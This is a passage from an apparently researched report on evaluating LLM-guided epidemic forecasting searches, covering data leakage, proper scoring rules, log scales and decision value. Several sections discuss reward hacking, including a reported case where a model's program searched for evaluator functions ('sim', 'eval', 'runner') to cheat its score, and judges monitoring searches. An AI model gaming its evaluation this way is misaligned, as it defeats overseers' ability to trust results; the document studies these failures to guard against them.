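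Researchers sometimes use final data deliberately. *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* used them to compare models in an idealised setting with perfect data. This comparison can show whether case reports contain information about future hospitalisations, but not how much of that information a forecaster could use in time.

Forecasters can partly correct for incomplete data with a nowcast, an estimate of the current situation. If first reports usually contain 80% of admissions, dividing 112 by 0.8 gives the true count of 140. *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams* describes a system that learns from past revisions and gives a probability distribution for the final value instead of a single corrected number.

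Nowcasts can also use other sources. Kandula and colleagues used Google searches and other online data to estimate the latest week's figure, which the CDC had not yet published. Without this estimate, the overall score of their disease transmission model was 8% worse, but their combination of eight models did equally well without it.

A nowcast depends on reporting delays staying much the same. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany* (Schienle, 2026) reports that nowcasts worked well overall in the 2024-25 season, but that some were too high in early January because of the Christmas break.

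A search that scores programs on final data would favour those without nowcasting, although they would do worse in real time. In the example, the nowcasting correction would raise an already complete count of 140 to 175 and make the forecast worse.

### What the language model already knows

Using only the data available at the time doesn't remove what a language model learned in training. Suppose a team tests a search on the winter of 2021-22 and gives it data only up to November 2021. The language model's training text probably covered the Omicron wave, so it could write a program that allows for admissions far above any earlier peak. Checking the data for future counts wouldn't reveal the problem, because there would be none.

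The program would need to contain only the timing of the surges, not any admission counts. In the six weeks with two surges, A averaged 13.8 and B averaged 16.7. A program that used A's wide interval in the two surge weeks and B's narrow one in the other four would average 12.0 and beat them both.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, uses the term parametric leakage for cases where a language model's parameters already contain information about the period being forecast. Cleaning the dataset can't remove that information. Splitting the data by date can't either, since the parameters may contain information about the holdout weeks as well as the validation window.

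Developers usually state a cutoff date for a model's knowledge, but Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, advise against relying on it. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 normally responded that it had no information about a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents that November. When the prompt gave the cutoff as November, the model produced the correct date. The researchers acknowledge that this may have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit.

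A model's release date is a safer limit on what its training data could cover. Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote ERA's COVID-19 programs, after the winter wave of 2024-25, so by that limit the training data could include some information about the wave.

Web searches restricted by date can also reveal information from after the cutoff. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. Even if every page had the right date, the search engine's ranking could reflect what people found important later.

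It is unclear how much any of this improves epidemic forecasts. Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that the problems they found inflated any published result. Lu and colleagues tested Claude on hospitalisation trends from 2021 and 2022, before Anthropic had released any version of it. Claude's training data may well have covered every wave in the test, but it was right only 55.7% of the time, about as often as their fixed model. A model can't necessarily work out what happened in Ohio in a particular week from the fact that a wave occurred.

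Some of what a language model has learned from past epidemics is legitimate to use in forecasting. For example, the fact that reporting slows down over Christmas will help next winter as well. A retrospective test becomes misleading when the program benefits from details of one wave. Someone reading the code could spot a suspicious date, but would find it harder to tell whether a wide prediction interval was chosen to allow for uncertainty in general or to fit what the model had learned about Omicron.

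Pretrained forecasting models, including several in EpiGuard's pool, raise a related problem because their very large training datasets may include the test series. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) recommends explicitly checking what information a model has had, but notes that the risk is not evidence that any particular model was trained on the test data.

Researchers in finance face the same difficulty when they test trading ideas on past prices. *The New Quant* (2025) suggests training only on text published before a strict cutoff date for each test period, and leaving a gap between the cutoff and the start of the test. A forecasting team could get a similar effect by using a language model released before the test season, although an older model will probably write worse programs.

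### How far back should the window go?

A short validation window is more relevant to next week, but a long one contains less noise. Suppose the true difference in accuracy between two programs changes steadily by *d* points a week, and each week's measured difference has independent noise with a standard deviation of σ. The average over the last *n* weeks is then, in effect, (*n* + 1)/2 weeks out of date. As an estimate of next week's difference, it has an expected squared error of

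$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \left(\frac{d\,(n+1)}{2}\right)^2.$$

The first term is noise, which shrinks as the window grows. The second is the error from using old data. The table gives the total when σ is 5.

| Weeks in window | Slow change (*d* = 0.1) | Fast change (*d* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| 26 | 2.8 | 17.4 |
| 52 | 7.5 | 63.7 |

Of these four windows, the 12-week one is best when change is slow and the six-week one is best when change is fast. A team choosing a window wouldn't know *d*, and a new variant can change the difference abruptly.

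Existing methods differ widely in how much past data they use. McDonald and colleagues trained their models on only the latest 21 days, in case conditions were changing, and for simplicity fitted each model to all 306 regions together. Kandula and colleagues weighted their influenza models using ten earlier seasons, with separate weights for each week of the season, so a forecast made in mid-December relied on how the models had done in previous Decembers. They left out the two seasons affected by the 2009 pandemic, which made the remaining seasons more alike but removed the best evidence of how the models coped with an unusual season.

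The number of weeks of past data may matter less than the conditions those weeks include. Ray and colleagues found no strong or consistent benefit from changing the length of the window they used to set model weights. They think the most promising approach is to make the weights depend on conditions such as the recent trend. When cases are rising, an ensemble could then favour models that did well in earlier rises. That would require data from several waves.

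Paleka and colleagues similarly recommend testing forecasters on several separate periods, each with its own forecast date, so that one major event can't determine every result. When a language model writes the forecasting programs, however, the older waves that would add variety are also the most likely to be covered in its training data.

Adding old surges to a validation window also means deciding how much they should count. A scores better if a third of the weeks in the window are surges, but B does if only a tenth are. A health agency that expects surges in more than 16% of the coming weeks should choose A, even after a long calm period.

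## Can a model lower its error score without forecasting better?

The improper score that CDC's FluSight contests used until the 2018-19 season let teams improve their expected results by submitting forecasts they didn't believe. The teams predicted what share of doctor visits would be for flu-like illness, and in which weeks the season would begin and peak. CDC used the multibin logarithmic score, which Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, writes as

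$$\log\left(\sum_{i=-d}^{d} p_{y+i}\right).$$

Here *y* is the category that occurred, *p* is the set of probabilities the forecaster gave, and *d* is a tolerance. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is zero. For the peak week, *d* was 1, so a forecaster who was certain of week 9 got a perfect score if the peak came in week 8, 9 or 10. For doctor visits, the tolerance was half a percentage point either way.

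### Ruling out the likeliest week

In one of Bracher's examples, a forecaster does best by giving no probability at all to the week she considers most likely.

| Peak week | What she believes | What gives the best expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 0% |
| 3 | 20% | 91% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 0% |
| 5 | 5% | 9% |
| 6 | 2.5% | 0% |

Her honest forecast has an expected score of −0.42, and the false one has −0.26. Probability placed on week 3 earns credit if the peak comes in week 2, 3 or 4, and probability placed on week 5 earns credit for weeks 4 to 6, so a forecast that uses only those two weeks earns credit for a peak in any week from 2 to 6. A hospital that took the false forecast literally would ignore week 2, even though she thinks there is a 60% chance that the peak will come then.

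Bracher shows that the multibin score is, apart from a constant, the ordinary logarithmic score of a blurred forecast. Blurring replaces each category's probability with the average over that category and its neighbours. Because the ordinary score is proper, a forecaster expects the best score when the blurred forecast matches her belief, so she has to submit a sharper forecast than she believes. For example, suppose she believes the chances for five successive weeks are 1/12, 1/4, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/12. She does best by submitting 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 for the middle three weeks, because blurring that forecast produces the chances she believes.

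Bracher applied this adjustment to the 2016-17 season's national forecasts from a leading team at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The adjusted forecasts scored better on all seven targets, although they contained no new information about influenza. For doctor visits one week ahead, the average score rose from −0.30 to −0.19, which is like raising the typical credited probability from 74% to 83%. The adjusted forecasts consisted of spikes with gaps of zero probability between them, and Bracher thought health experts were unlikely to find them useful.

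Nicholas Reich, a biostatistician at the University of Massachusetts, and other FluSight researchers acknowledged that the score was improper but argued that it measured "accuracy of practical significance". Later corrections to the data also had little effect on it. After Bracher criticised the score in a 2019 letter to the journal *PNAS*, Reich and colleagues published a reply about how useful different scores are in public health. Bracher suggested evaluating forecasts with a proper score and publishing measures that are easier to interpret alongside it. This seems the better solution, because a score that encourages forecasters to misstate their probabilities makes the forecasts harder to interpret.

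*Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno* reports that from the 2019-20 season, FluSight gave credit only for the probability on the category that occurred. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* attributes the change to Bracher's criticism and the reply. A much smaller flaw remained, because FluSight raised every score below −10 to −10. A forecaster who thought a category had less than about a 0.005% chance could report zero without risking a lower score, and move that probability to other categories.

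Bracher strongly doubted that any team had gamed the score on purpose, but warned that a team could do so unknowingly by tuning its model to the score on past seasons. One team avoided this problem by choosing its ensemble weights with the ordinary logarithmic score. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* explains that the team used this score because it is proper. An automated search on the multibin score would be especially likely to run into the problem. Among thousands of programs, some would produce forecasts that were too sharp or a week off, and the search would keep developing them because they scored well.

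### What a proper score leaves open

The WIS doesn't have this flaw. If a program's quantiles are those of the true distribution, no other program can have a lower expected WIS, however the evaluator weights the weeks and places. But no real program's quantiles match the true distribution exactly, and when a search compares two imperfect programs, which one scores better can depend entirely on the weights.

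Suppose one state will have 1,000 admissions and another will have 20. Program Q predicts 20% too many in both, so it is wrong by 200 in the first and by 4 in the second. If programs give only a median, their WIS equals the absolute error, so the same percentage error counts 50 times as much in the large state. The table compares Q with a rival, P. The last column measures error as the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and the outcome.

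| Program | Forecast for 1,000 admissions | Forecast for 20 admissions | Average error, raw counts | Average error, log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1,180 | 28 | 94 | 0.25 |
| Q | 1,200 | 24 | 102 | 0.18 |

P's error is slightly lower in the large state and twice as high in the small one, so P scores better on raw counts but worse on the log scale, where a 20% overestimate counts as 0.18 in both states. Weeks with high counts also weigh more in the raw score, so a search that uses it mostly favours programs that do well in large states near the peak. CDC's evaluations divide a model's WIS by that of a simple baseline, but this doesn't change the ranking if all the models forecast the same places and weeks.

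Bracher and colleagues consider the extra weight on high counts desirable because it emphasizes the places and times that matter most for public health. A 20% error in the large state could leave 200 patients without a bed. But scoring on raw counts gives little weight to early growth, when admissions are still low and a warning gives hospitals the most time to prepare.

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, recommend also scoring the logarithms of the counts. The evaluator takes the logarithm of each predicted quantile and of the outcome, and then calculates the WIS as usual. The score stays proper. It measures relative error, and it also measures how well a program predicted the growth rate. If admissions grow from a known starting point at an average rate *r* for *t* weeks, and the program predicts a rate $\hat r$, then

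$$|\log \hat y - \log y| = t\,|\hat r - r|.$$

Scoring forecasts on raw counts penalizes overestimates of the growth rate more than equal underestimates. Suppose a state has 100 admissions and the true growth rate is 0.2 a week, which leads to 223 admissions after four weeks. A program that assumes a rate of 0.1 predicts 149, which is about 73 too low. One that assumes 0.3 predicts 332, which is about 109 too high. Both programs misjudge the growth rate by the same amount, and both have an error of 0.4 on the log scale. On raw counts, however, the program that underestimates growth has an error one third smaller, so a search would select it.

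Bosse and colleagues rescored forecasts from the European COVID-19 hub on a log scale, and the models' rankings changed for every horizon, place and type of target they examined. The log scale penalized models more for missing the start of a rise and less for missing the fall after a peak. The hub's ensemble ranked first on both scales, which suggests that its lead did not depend on the choice of scale.

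### What logarithms cost

Zero has no logarithm, so Bosse and colleagues add 1 to every count before taking its logarithm. Small misses can still produce large errors when counts are low. If a program predicts zero admissions and two people are admitted, its error is log 3, or 1.10. In a state with 1,000 admissions, a program would have to predict 3,002, which is 2,002 too many, to make an equally large error.

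Small counts also vary more by chance, relative to their size. If admissions follow a Poisson distribution, a state that averages 1,000 a week typically varies by about 32, or 3%, while a state that averages 4 varies by about 2, or 50%. No program can predict this variation, so using the log scale makes a search more likely to select programs that were lucky in small states. A square-root scale would make purely Poisson variation about the same size in every state. The logarithm is the right choice if typical errors grow in proportion to the count, as they do when programs predict growth rates about equally well everywhere. Real epidemics have both Poisson variation and variation that grows in proportion to the count.

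The order of the steps also matters, because calculating the WIS on raw counts and then taking the logarithm of each score makes the score improper. This can greatly affect how forecasters A (80 to 130) and B (95 to 105) compare when admissions are 102 in a calm week and 150 in a surge.

| Method | B has the better average if surges make up less than |
|---|---|
| WIS on raw counts | 16% of weeks |
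| WIS on the logarithms of counts | 18% of weeks |
| Logarithm of the raw WIS | 76% of weeks |

Taking logarithms of the counts hardly affects the comparison, but taking logarithms of the scores favours B's narrow interval even if surges occur in three weeks out of four, because it shrinks the heavy penalties for missing a surge. A programmer setting up a search could easily transform the scores instead of the counts by mistake, and a fresh holdout scored with the same code would not reveal the error.

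### What changed when the search used a log scale

In *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) tested Google's approach on influenza, COVID-19 and RSV, and also submitted forecasts in real time. They ran ablations on past data, changing or removing parts of the system to see what each contributed, and found that optimising distance measures on a log scale prevented reward hacking.

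The search in ERA's first COVID-19 study used the WIS on raw counts. Such a search can favor a program like P, which neglects small states, or one that consistently underestimates growth. These are general weaknesses of the raw scale, and other shortcuts may also have been possible. The ablations are evidence that the choice of scale affects what kind of program a search produces, as well as how evaluators rank finished programs.

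The log scale can't prevent every kind of reward hacking, since a program that gets hold of the true counts has an error of zero on any scale. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes an attempt to cheat in a search for ways to schedule cloud computing. The language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote a program that looked through the functions running at the time for names such as "sim", "eval" and "runner", then tried to use those functions to score possible answers and pick the best. The researchers discovered the problem by reading the code. They discarded every solution that scored above 0.015, because genuine solutions scored at most about 0.01 and cheating ones typically exceeded 0.015.

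A forecasting team could likewise reject any program with an implausibly low WIS. This would catch a program that copied all the counts it was supposed to forecast, but probably not one that used a few leaked counts to improve its score by 5%. The limit would also have to be set low, because no one knows how low a WIS legitimate forecasting can achieve.

The second ablation concerned an automated judge used during the search. According to Martinson and colleagues, the judge ensured that the programs kept to the structure of complex scientific theories. ERA's earlier programs sometimes didn't, as with the mislabelled graph neural network, and experts read their code only after the search ended. A judge used during the search can flag a shortcut before the search builds dozens of later programs on it.

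*SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward hacking by coding agents, includes a similar method. A language model reviews the history of the search, including code changes and scores, and assesses whether the search is exploiting its measure. If it finds signs of this, the prompts used to generate later programs include a warning.

When a judge checks whether programs follow a theory, its approval becomes part of what the search optimises. The search could favour code that looks faithful, with the right function names and comments, over code that implements the theory. Independent experts could check for this by reading a sample of approved programs. Even code that implements the theory may forecast badly, because the theory may be wrong or need data the program doesn't have. The judge is most useful when people want to know why a program works, or want an ensemble whose models actually use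 different methods.

### Capable language models and exaggerated growth

A poorly chosen measure can also make a worse forecaster look better. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked up to 30 language models per test to forecast series of numbers. They compared the models' forecast accuracy with their ranking on an index that combines results from many benchmarks. In one test, the models saw 60 steps of a simulated epidemic's growth and forecast up to 210 steps ahead. An intervention later reversed the growth, but the models had no information about it.

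Merrill and colleagues scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which the WIS approximates. The table shows the rank correlation between capability and accuracy, which is positive if more capable models tended to forecast better.

| Series | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics, growth then decline | −0.62 |
| Simulated linear growth, with similar falls | +0.61 |
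| COVID-19 cases, 30 to 210 days ahead | −0.54 |
| Measles, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| Measles, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Influenza, CDC surveillance data | +0.14 |

The more capable models detected accelerating growth and extrapolated it further. Their 0.9 quantiles were much too high when growth ended, while their 0.1 quantiles changed little. In a related test on hyperinflation in Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise prices but still followed the trend, and its medians were about seven million times too high.

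The measles data are the strongest evidence from real outbreaks, covering 1,339 state seasons from 1928 to 1962 that Merrill and colleagues did not select for severity. The researchers chose the COVID-19 series because the growth had ended, so the COVID-19 results don't show how often the problem would occur in practice. Giving the models the country and start date for COVID-19 changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. That change could reflect useful knowledge about epidemics or memorized data about what happened in that country.

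The scores in the table use a median and a single 80% interval. A measure based on one threshold can hide the problem completely. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave to an event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose two forecasters, C and D, both give a 90% chance of more than 100 admissions, and 150 people are admitted. Both get a Brier score of 0.01, even if one thought 150 admissions much more likely than the other did.

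| Forecaster | Median | 80% interval | Brier score for "more than 100" | WIS, raw counts | WIS, log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 160 | 100 to 300 | 0.01 | 16.7 | 0.09 |
| D | 160 | 100 to 3,000 | 0.01 | 196.7 | 0.25 |

The Brier score depends only on the probability of exceeding 100, so both forecasts get the same score. On raw counts, D has a far worse WIS because its upper limit is so high. Merrill and colleagues found this kind of disagreement in forecasts for a computer strategy game. For quantities that often fell sharply, capability correlated at +0.50 with accuracy on a threshold measure and at −0.50 with accuracy on the CRPS, although both measures scored the same forecasts. Scoring at several thresholds, including some very high ones, would have shown the difference.

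The example also shows a disadvantage of the log scale. D's score is nearly 12 times C's on raw counts, but less than three times C's on the log scale. A search on the log scale would therefore be less likely to reject a program with absurdly high upper limits. Such limits could make a forecast useless to a hospital that plans for bad outcomes.

These results don't imply that a more capable language model will write worse forecasting programs. In the study, the models produced the quantiles themselves, while in ERA they write code that the search then tests. The WIS includes high quantiles, so the search can detect exaggerated growth as long as the validation window contains waves that ended. The hubs forecast only up to three weeks ahead. For measles, the more capable models were clearly better at two weeks, and their advantage disappeared only at about eight weeks. Influenza showed no clear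 relationship between capability and forecast quality, perhaps because its growth is less explosive. The risk would be greater if a health agency used such a system to forecast a new disease several months ahead.

### Using several measures

Most large evaluations report more than one measure. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) uses both WIS relative to a baseline and coverage, which is the share of outcomes that fall inside the prediction intervals. Google Research (2026) ranked its 2025-26 forecasts by WIS on log-transformed values. *Multi-model approach to understand and predict past and future dengue epidemic dynamics* cautions that a model can get a reasonably good WIS by repeating recent values, because large changes are rare over a few weeks. A measure restricted to weeks of rapid change would reveal this, as would a comparison with a baseline that repeats the last count.

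A model's own error also doesn't show how much the model would improve an ensemble. Dudley and Eisenberg (2025) argue in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* that infectious disease forecasters should prioritize independence, since models that make the same mistakes add little to one another. Suppose an existing model's errors have a variance of 1. Averaging it with a near copy, whose errors have the same variance and a 0.95 correlation with the original's, lowers the variance only to 0.98. Averaging it with a worse model, whose errors have a variance of 1.2 but a correlation of only 0.3, lowers it to 0.71. A search that ranks programs by their individual scores would choose the near copy.

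A team could combine several of these measures into the score that guides the search. If each one is proper and has a fixed positive weight, the combined score is proper too. The weights still determine how much one measure can worsen in exchange for an improvement in another. ERA's season-long average WIS was 26 on raw counts, whereas a typical WIS on the log scale is a fraction of 1, so a simple sum of the two would behave almost exactly like the raw WIS. The team has to decide how many admissions an improvement of 0.01 on the log scale is worth, and a different choice could change which model scores best.

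Coverage is riskier to optimise because it isn't a proper score. A program could achieve exactly 80% coverage by giving an enormous interval in four weeks out of five and an interval that can't contain the outcome in the fifth. Adding the WIS to the score rules out this extreme, but milder versions are still possible. For example, if a program's 80% intervals contain only 40% of outcomes in ten large states but 90% in forty small ones, its overall coverage is exactly 80%.

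A search that needs to raise overall coverage is likely to find first that it can widen the intervals in small states. This is easy and adds little to the WIS on raw counts, while fixing the forecasts for large states might require a better model. With a median and a single 80% interval, ten extra admissions of width add at most 0.67 points to a state's WIS. The penalty would be much larger on the log scale, since ten admissions is a large change for a small state. The team could also require good coverage separately in large states, small states, rising weeks and falling weeks. But six weeks of data contain few rises and falls, so programs could easily pass some of those tests by luck.

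A team can test the finished program, and only the finished program, on measures the search didn't use. For example, a team that searches on the log-scale WIS could check the raw WIS, coverage in the largest states and errors around peaks. A program that leads on both the log and raw scales is less likely to rank well just because of how the score weights places and weeks. As with a reused holdout, these measures stop being an independent check if the team keeps rerunning the search until they look good.

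## Does a lower error score make forecasts more useful to public health?

A program found by a search may be of little use to a health agency even if its low WIS isn't due to luck or leaked data and stays low the following winter. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a forecast's quality (how closely it matches what happened) from its value in a particular decision. In the studies it reviewed, the paper found no explicit link between how researchers had scored a disease forecast and how anyone had used it.

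A forecast's value is the loss that people avoid by acting on it. If a hospital would have hired the same number of nurses without the forecast, the forecast had no value for that decision, however accurate it was.

### How many beds to staff

A hospital has to decide how many beds to staff for influenza patients next week. Each staffed bed costs *C*, and each patient who arrives to find no bed causes a loss *L*. If the hospital staffs *x* beds and *y* patients arrive, the total is

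$$Cx + L\max(0,\,y-x).$$

One more bed costs *C* for certain and saves *L* if the hospital needs it. The hospital should therefore keep adding beds until the chance of needing the next one falls to *C*/*L*. This number of beds is the forecast's quantile at level 1 − *C*/*L*. If a missing bed costs ten times as much as a staffed one, the hospital should prepare for the 0.9 quantile.

Forecasters A and B from the first section both gave a median of 100, but A's 80% interval ran from 80 to 130 and B's from 95 to 105. The table applies their forecasts to three hospitals that each lose 10 for every patient without a bed. The last four columns show how much more each hospital loses than if it had known the number of patients in advance.

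| Cost of a staffed bed | Beds, using A | Beds, using B | 102 patients, A | 102 patients, B | 150 patients, A | 150 patients, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 105 | 28 | 3 | 180 | 405 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 250 | 250 |
| 9 | 80 | 95 | 22 | 7 | 70 | 55 |

The hospital with cheap beds should use A if more than 10% of weeks bring a surge of 150 patients. The hospital with expensive beds should always use B, and the middle one has the same loss with either forecast. Each forecast's WIS is exactly the average of its three losses divided by five. As found earlier, B has the better WIS until surges make up 16% of weeks. If the true share is 12%, a search using WIS will pick B, although the hospital with cheap beds, which most needs to avoid a shortage, would do better with A.

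The WIS therefore already measures decision value for an imaginary group of users whose preparation costs differ. The hubs' 23 quantiles correspond to 23 such users, all weighted equally. Gerding and colleagues point out that researchers chose equal weights to approximate the CRPS, not to match any public health decision. Few real hospitals resemble the one in the bottom row, which prepares for so few patients that it expects to exceed that number in nine weeks out of ten.

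### Dividing a limited supply

In a shortage, an agency may have to divide a fixed stock of ventilators or medicines among states. Gerding and colleagues designed the allocation score for this decision. They first find the division of the *K* available units that would leave the least unmet need if the forecast were right. Once they know the actual need $y_i$ in each state, they count the unmet need that this division would have left, and subtract the part that nobody could have avoided because the stock was too small:

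$$\sum_i \max(0,\,y_i-x_i) \;-\; \max\!\Big(0,\,\sum_i y_i-K\Big).$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of units that state *i* receives. Lower scores are better, and the score is proper.

The best division gives every state the same predicted chance of running short. If one state had a higher chance than another, moving a unit from the second to the first would reduce the expected unmet need. Each state therefore receives the same quantile of its own forecast, chosen so that the amounts add up to *K*.

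Suppose an agency has 150 units to divide between two states that will need 100 and 50. One forecast is far too low in both states, and another is close in both. If each forecast's uncertainty is proportional to its median, the agency will divide the units in proportion to the medians.

| Forecast | Medians | Average error of medians | Units sent | Avoidable unmet need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 and 25 | 37.5 | 100 and 50 | 0 |
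| Close | 90 and 60 | 10 | 90 and 60 | 10 |

The low forecast divides the stock perfectly because its ratio between the states is right. The close forecast sends ten units to a state that can't use them while the other state runs short. The difference between the forecasts matters only when the stock is near the total need. With 120 units, neither forecast sends any state more than it can use, and with 180 units, neither leaves a shortage, so both would score zero in either case.

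Gerding and colleagues applied the score to forecasts of daily COVID-19 hospital admissions, made two weeks ahead during the Omicron wave, with an imaginary stock of 15,000 units. The results for 3 January 2022, when hospitals admitted 19,581 people, included the following.

| Forecast | Avoidable unmet need | Average WIS |
|---|---|---|
| CU-select | 669 | 133 |
| Division by population, no forecast | 865 | – |
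| The hub's ensemble | 873 | 159 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 995 | 91 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 1,358 | 102 |

JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best WIS of ten models but the third-worst allocation score. Allocating resources based on its forecasts would have given too much to states such as Pennsylvania and Michigan, and too little to Florida and California. CU-select's forecasts were generally too low, which worsened its WIS, but they more closely matched the states' relative needs.

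Over 13 weeks, the rankings by WIS and by allocation were much more alike. The same four models led both, though the model with the best WIS came fourth on allocation. Dividing the stock by population left less avoidable need than using any individual model. Only the hub's ensemble did better, leaving an average of 389 units of avoidable need, compared with 464 when the stock was divided by population.

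The exercise was hypothetical, and not every admitted patient needs the same equipment. The teams also submitted quantiles without knowing about this score, and Gerding and colleagues had to fill in the rest of each distribution, which makes the score improper when applied afterwards. They suggest a hub could avoid this by asking teams for allocations directly.

A search that used the allocation score as its target might return something like the low forecast. An agency that used that forecast to decide how many units to buy would buy half of what it needed.

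### One score for many users

The best argument for keeping the WIS is that the same forecast of admissions may reach people with different needs, such as a hospital manager, a state official with a stock of medicines, and a journalist. Gerding and colleagues accept that no single score would suit all these users, and that some uses, such as keeping the public informed, may be impossible to express as a numerical loss. A program tuned to one agency's ventilator problem could easily be worse for everyone else. The WIS covers the whole range of quantiles in every state, so a program can't neglect most users and still score well.

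Users with a simple preparation decision can also get what they need from the hubs' existing data. The hospital in the top row of the first table could compare models by the accuracy of their 0.9 quantiles alone, which only requires breaking down the average that the hub already calculates. Decisions that depend on several states or weeks at once need more than this breakdown, because the hubs score each state and week separately.

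So the WIS is a sensible default for a search that has to serve many users. A large improvement in WIS will probably help most of them, but a 2% improvement, even if real, is weak evidence that a particular hospital should switch models.

### Missing the turn

Many decisions depend on when a wave will start, peak or end. US forecasts of COVID-19 cases show that a forecast can beat its benchmark and still fail at these times. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams, made one to four weeks ahead. The hub's ensemble had a lower WIS than a baseline that repeats the latest count, overall and in each of four phases (rising, peak, falling and low).

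During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% intervals of COVID-19 case forecasts contained the reported count less than half the time. In November 2020, even the ensemble's one-week intervals for states and territories missed the reported count more than half the time. After several surges with such misses, CDC stopped posting the case forecasts in December 2021. The last set it posted had the worst weighted interval score (WIS) on record, and in most places the reported cases fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon.

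The baseline always predicts a flat line, yet it scored better than most teams' models in rising and falling phases because its intervals were wider. A search that compared these forecasts in those phases would have ranked the baseline above most of its rivals. That ranking would have correctly penalised the rivals' overconfidence, but the baseline's forecasts could not have helped an official who wanted to know whether cases were about to rise.

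Forecasts of deaths were more reliable than forecasts of cases, but Lopez and colleagues note that they are less useful for a quick response because deaths come later than cases. An agency that chose its forecasts by accuracy could end up with accurate predictions that arrive too late to act on.

The German forecasts for 2024-25 had a milder version of the problem. Schienle reports that the forecasts were well calibrated overall and that most models beat simple benchmarks, but many predicted curves that were too flat and turned down too early. For example, they predicted that hospital admissions with severe respiratory infections would start falling in late January instead of mid-February. A hospital that relied on them might have released extra staff weeks too soon. The weeks around a peak are a small part of a season, so errors there can have little effect on the average score. However,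 all the models forecast the same winter, so one late peak can't show that they usually predict a decline too early.

A forecast's median curve can correctly be flat even when a peak is certain. Suppose one of the next five weeks will have 200 admissions and the others 100, and the peak is equally likely to fall in any of them. Each week then has an 80% chance of 100 admissions, so the correct median is 100 every week. Forecasting the true quantiles for each week minimizes the expected WIS, but a hospital planning for its worst week would need a separate forecast of the peak's height.

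Some agencies now assess the trend's direction as well as the count. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* (Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) scored forecasts by a per-capita WIS and, separately, by the probabilities they gave to ordered trend categories. It then looked for combinations of models that no other combination could beat on one score without doing worse on the other. This leaves forecast users to choose between counts and trends.

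CDC has promoted its newest tool, a website launched in October, for how early it gives information. The site identifies state-level peaks two to three weeks earlier than previous approaches, according to WSB-TV's *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever* (2026). Lead time is closer to what a hospital wants than average error is. But if lead time is the only measure, a program can score well by announcing a peak every week.

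### Why not score only the surges?

Comparing models only in weeks when admissions jumped rewards alarmism, even if surges matter most. When people judge forecasters only after disasters, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes this problem with examples from several fields. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court convicted six scientists who had not warned the public, and a higher court later acquitted them.

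Lerch and colleagues demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes and three forecasts. The perfect forecast used all the information available in advance. The unconditional forecast gave the long-run distribution every time, and the extremist forecast added a large constant to the perfect one. The table shows each forecast's average CRPS, where lower is better.

| Forecast | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes only | All outcomes, weighted towards high values |
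|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist forecast scores by far the worst overall but scores best when only the highest outcomes count. A proper score becomes improper when the evaluator chooses which weeks to count by looking at the outcomes. A forecaster who knows that a week will count only if a surge occurs should, to get the best score, write every forecast as if the surge were certain.

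The last column uses a threshold-weighted CRPS, which remains proper. For a forecast with cumulative distribution *F*, where *F*(*z*) is the predicted chance of at most *z* admissions, it is

$$\int w(z)\,\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}(y\le z)\big)^2\,dz.$$

The squared term is the Brier score for whether admissions stay at or below *z*. The weight *w*(*z*) can be 1 above a hospital's capacity and 0 below it. Because the weight depends on the threshold *z* and not on the outcome *y*, calm weeks are still scored, and predicting a surge in a calm week makes the score worse.

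For example, suppose capacity is 120 admissions a week, and each week brings either 102 admissions or a surge of 150. Surges occur in one week out of ten. One forecaster gives a surge a 10% chance every week, and another gives it a 90% chance.

| Predicted chance of a surge | Score in the surge week | Score in a calm week | Average over ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.3 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 24.3 | 21.9 |

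Counting only the surge week makes the alarmist look far better. Over all ten weeks, the other forecaster clearly wins.

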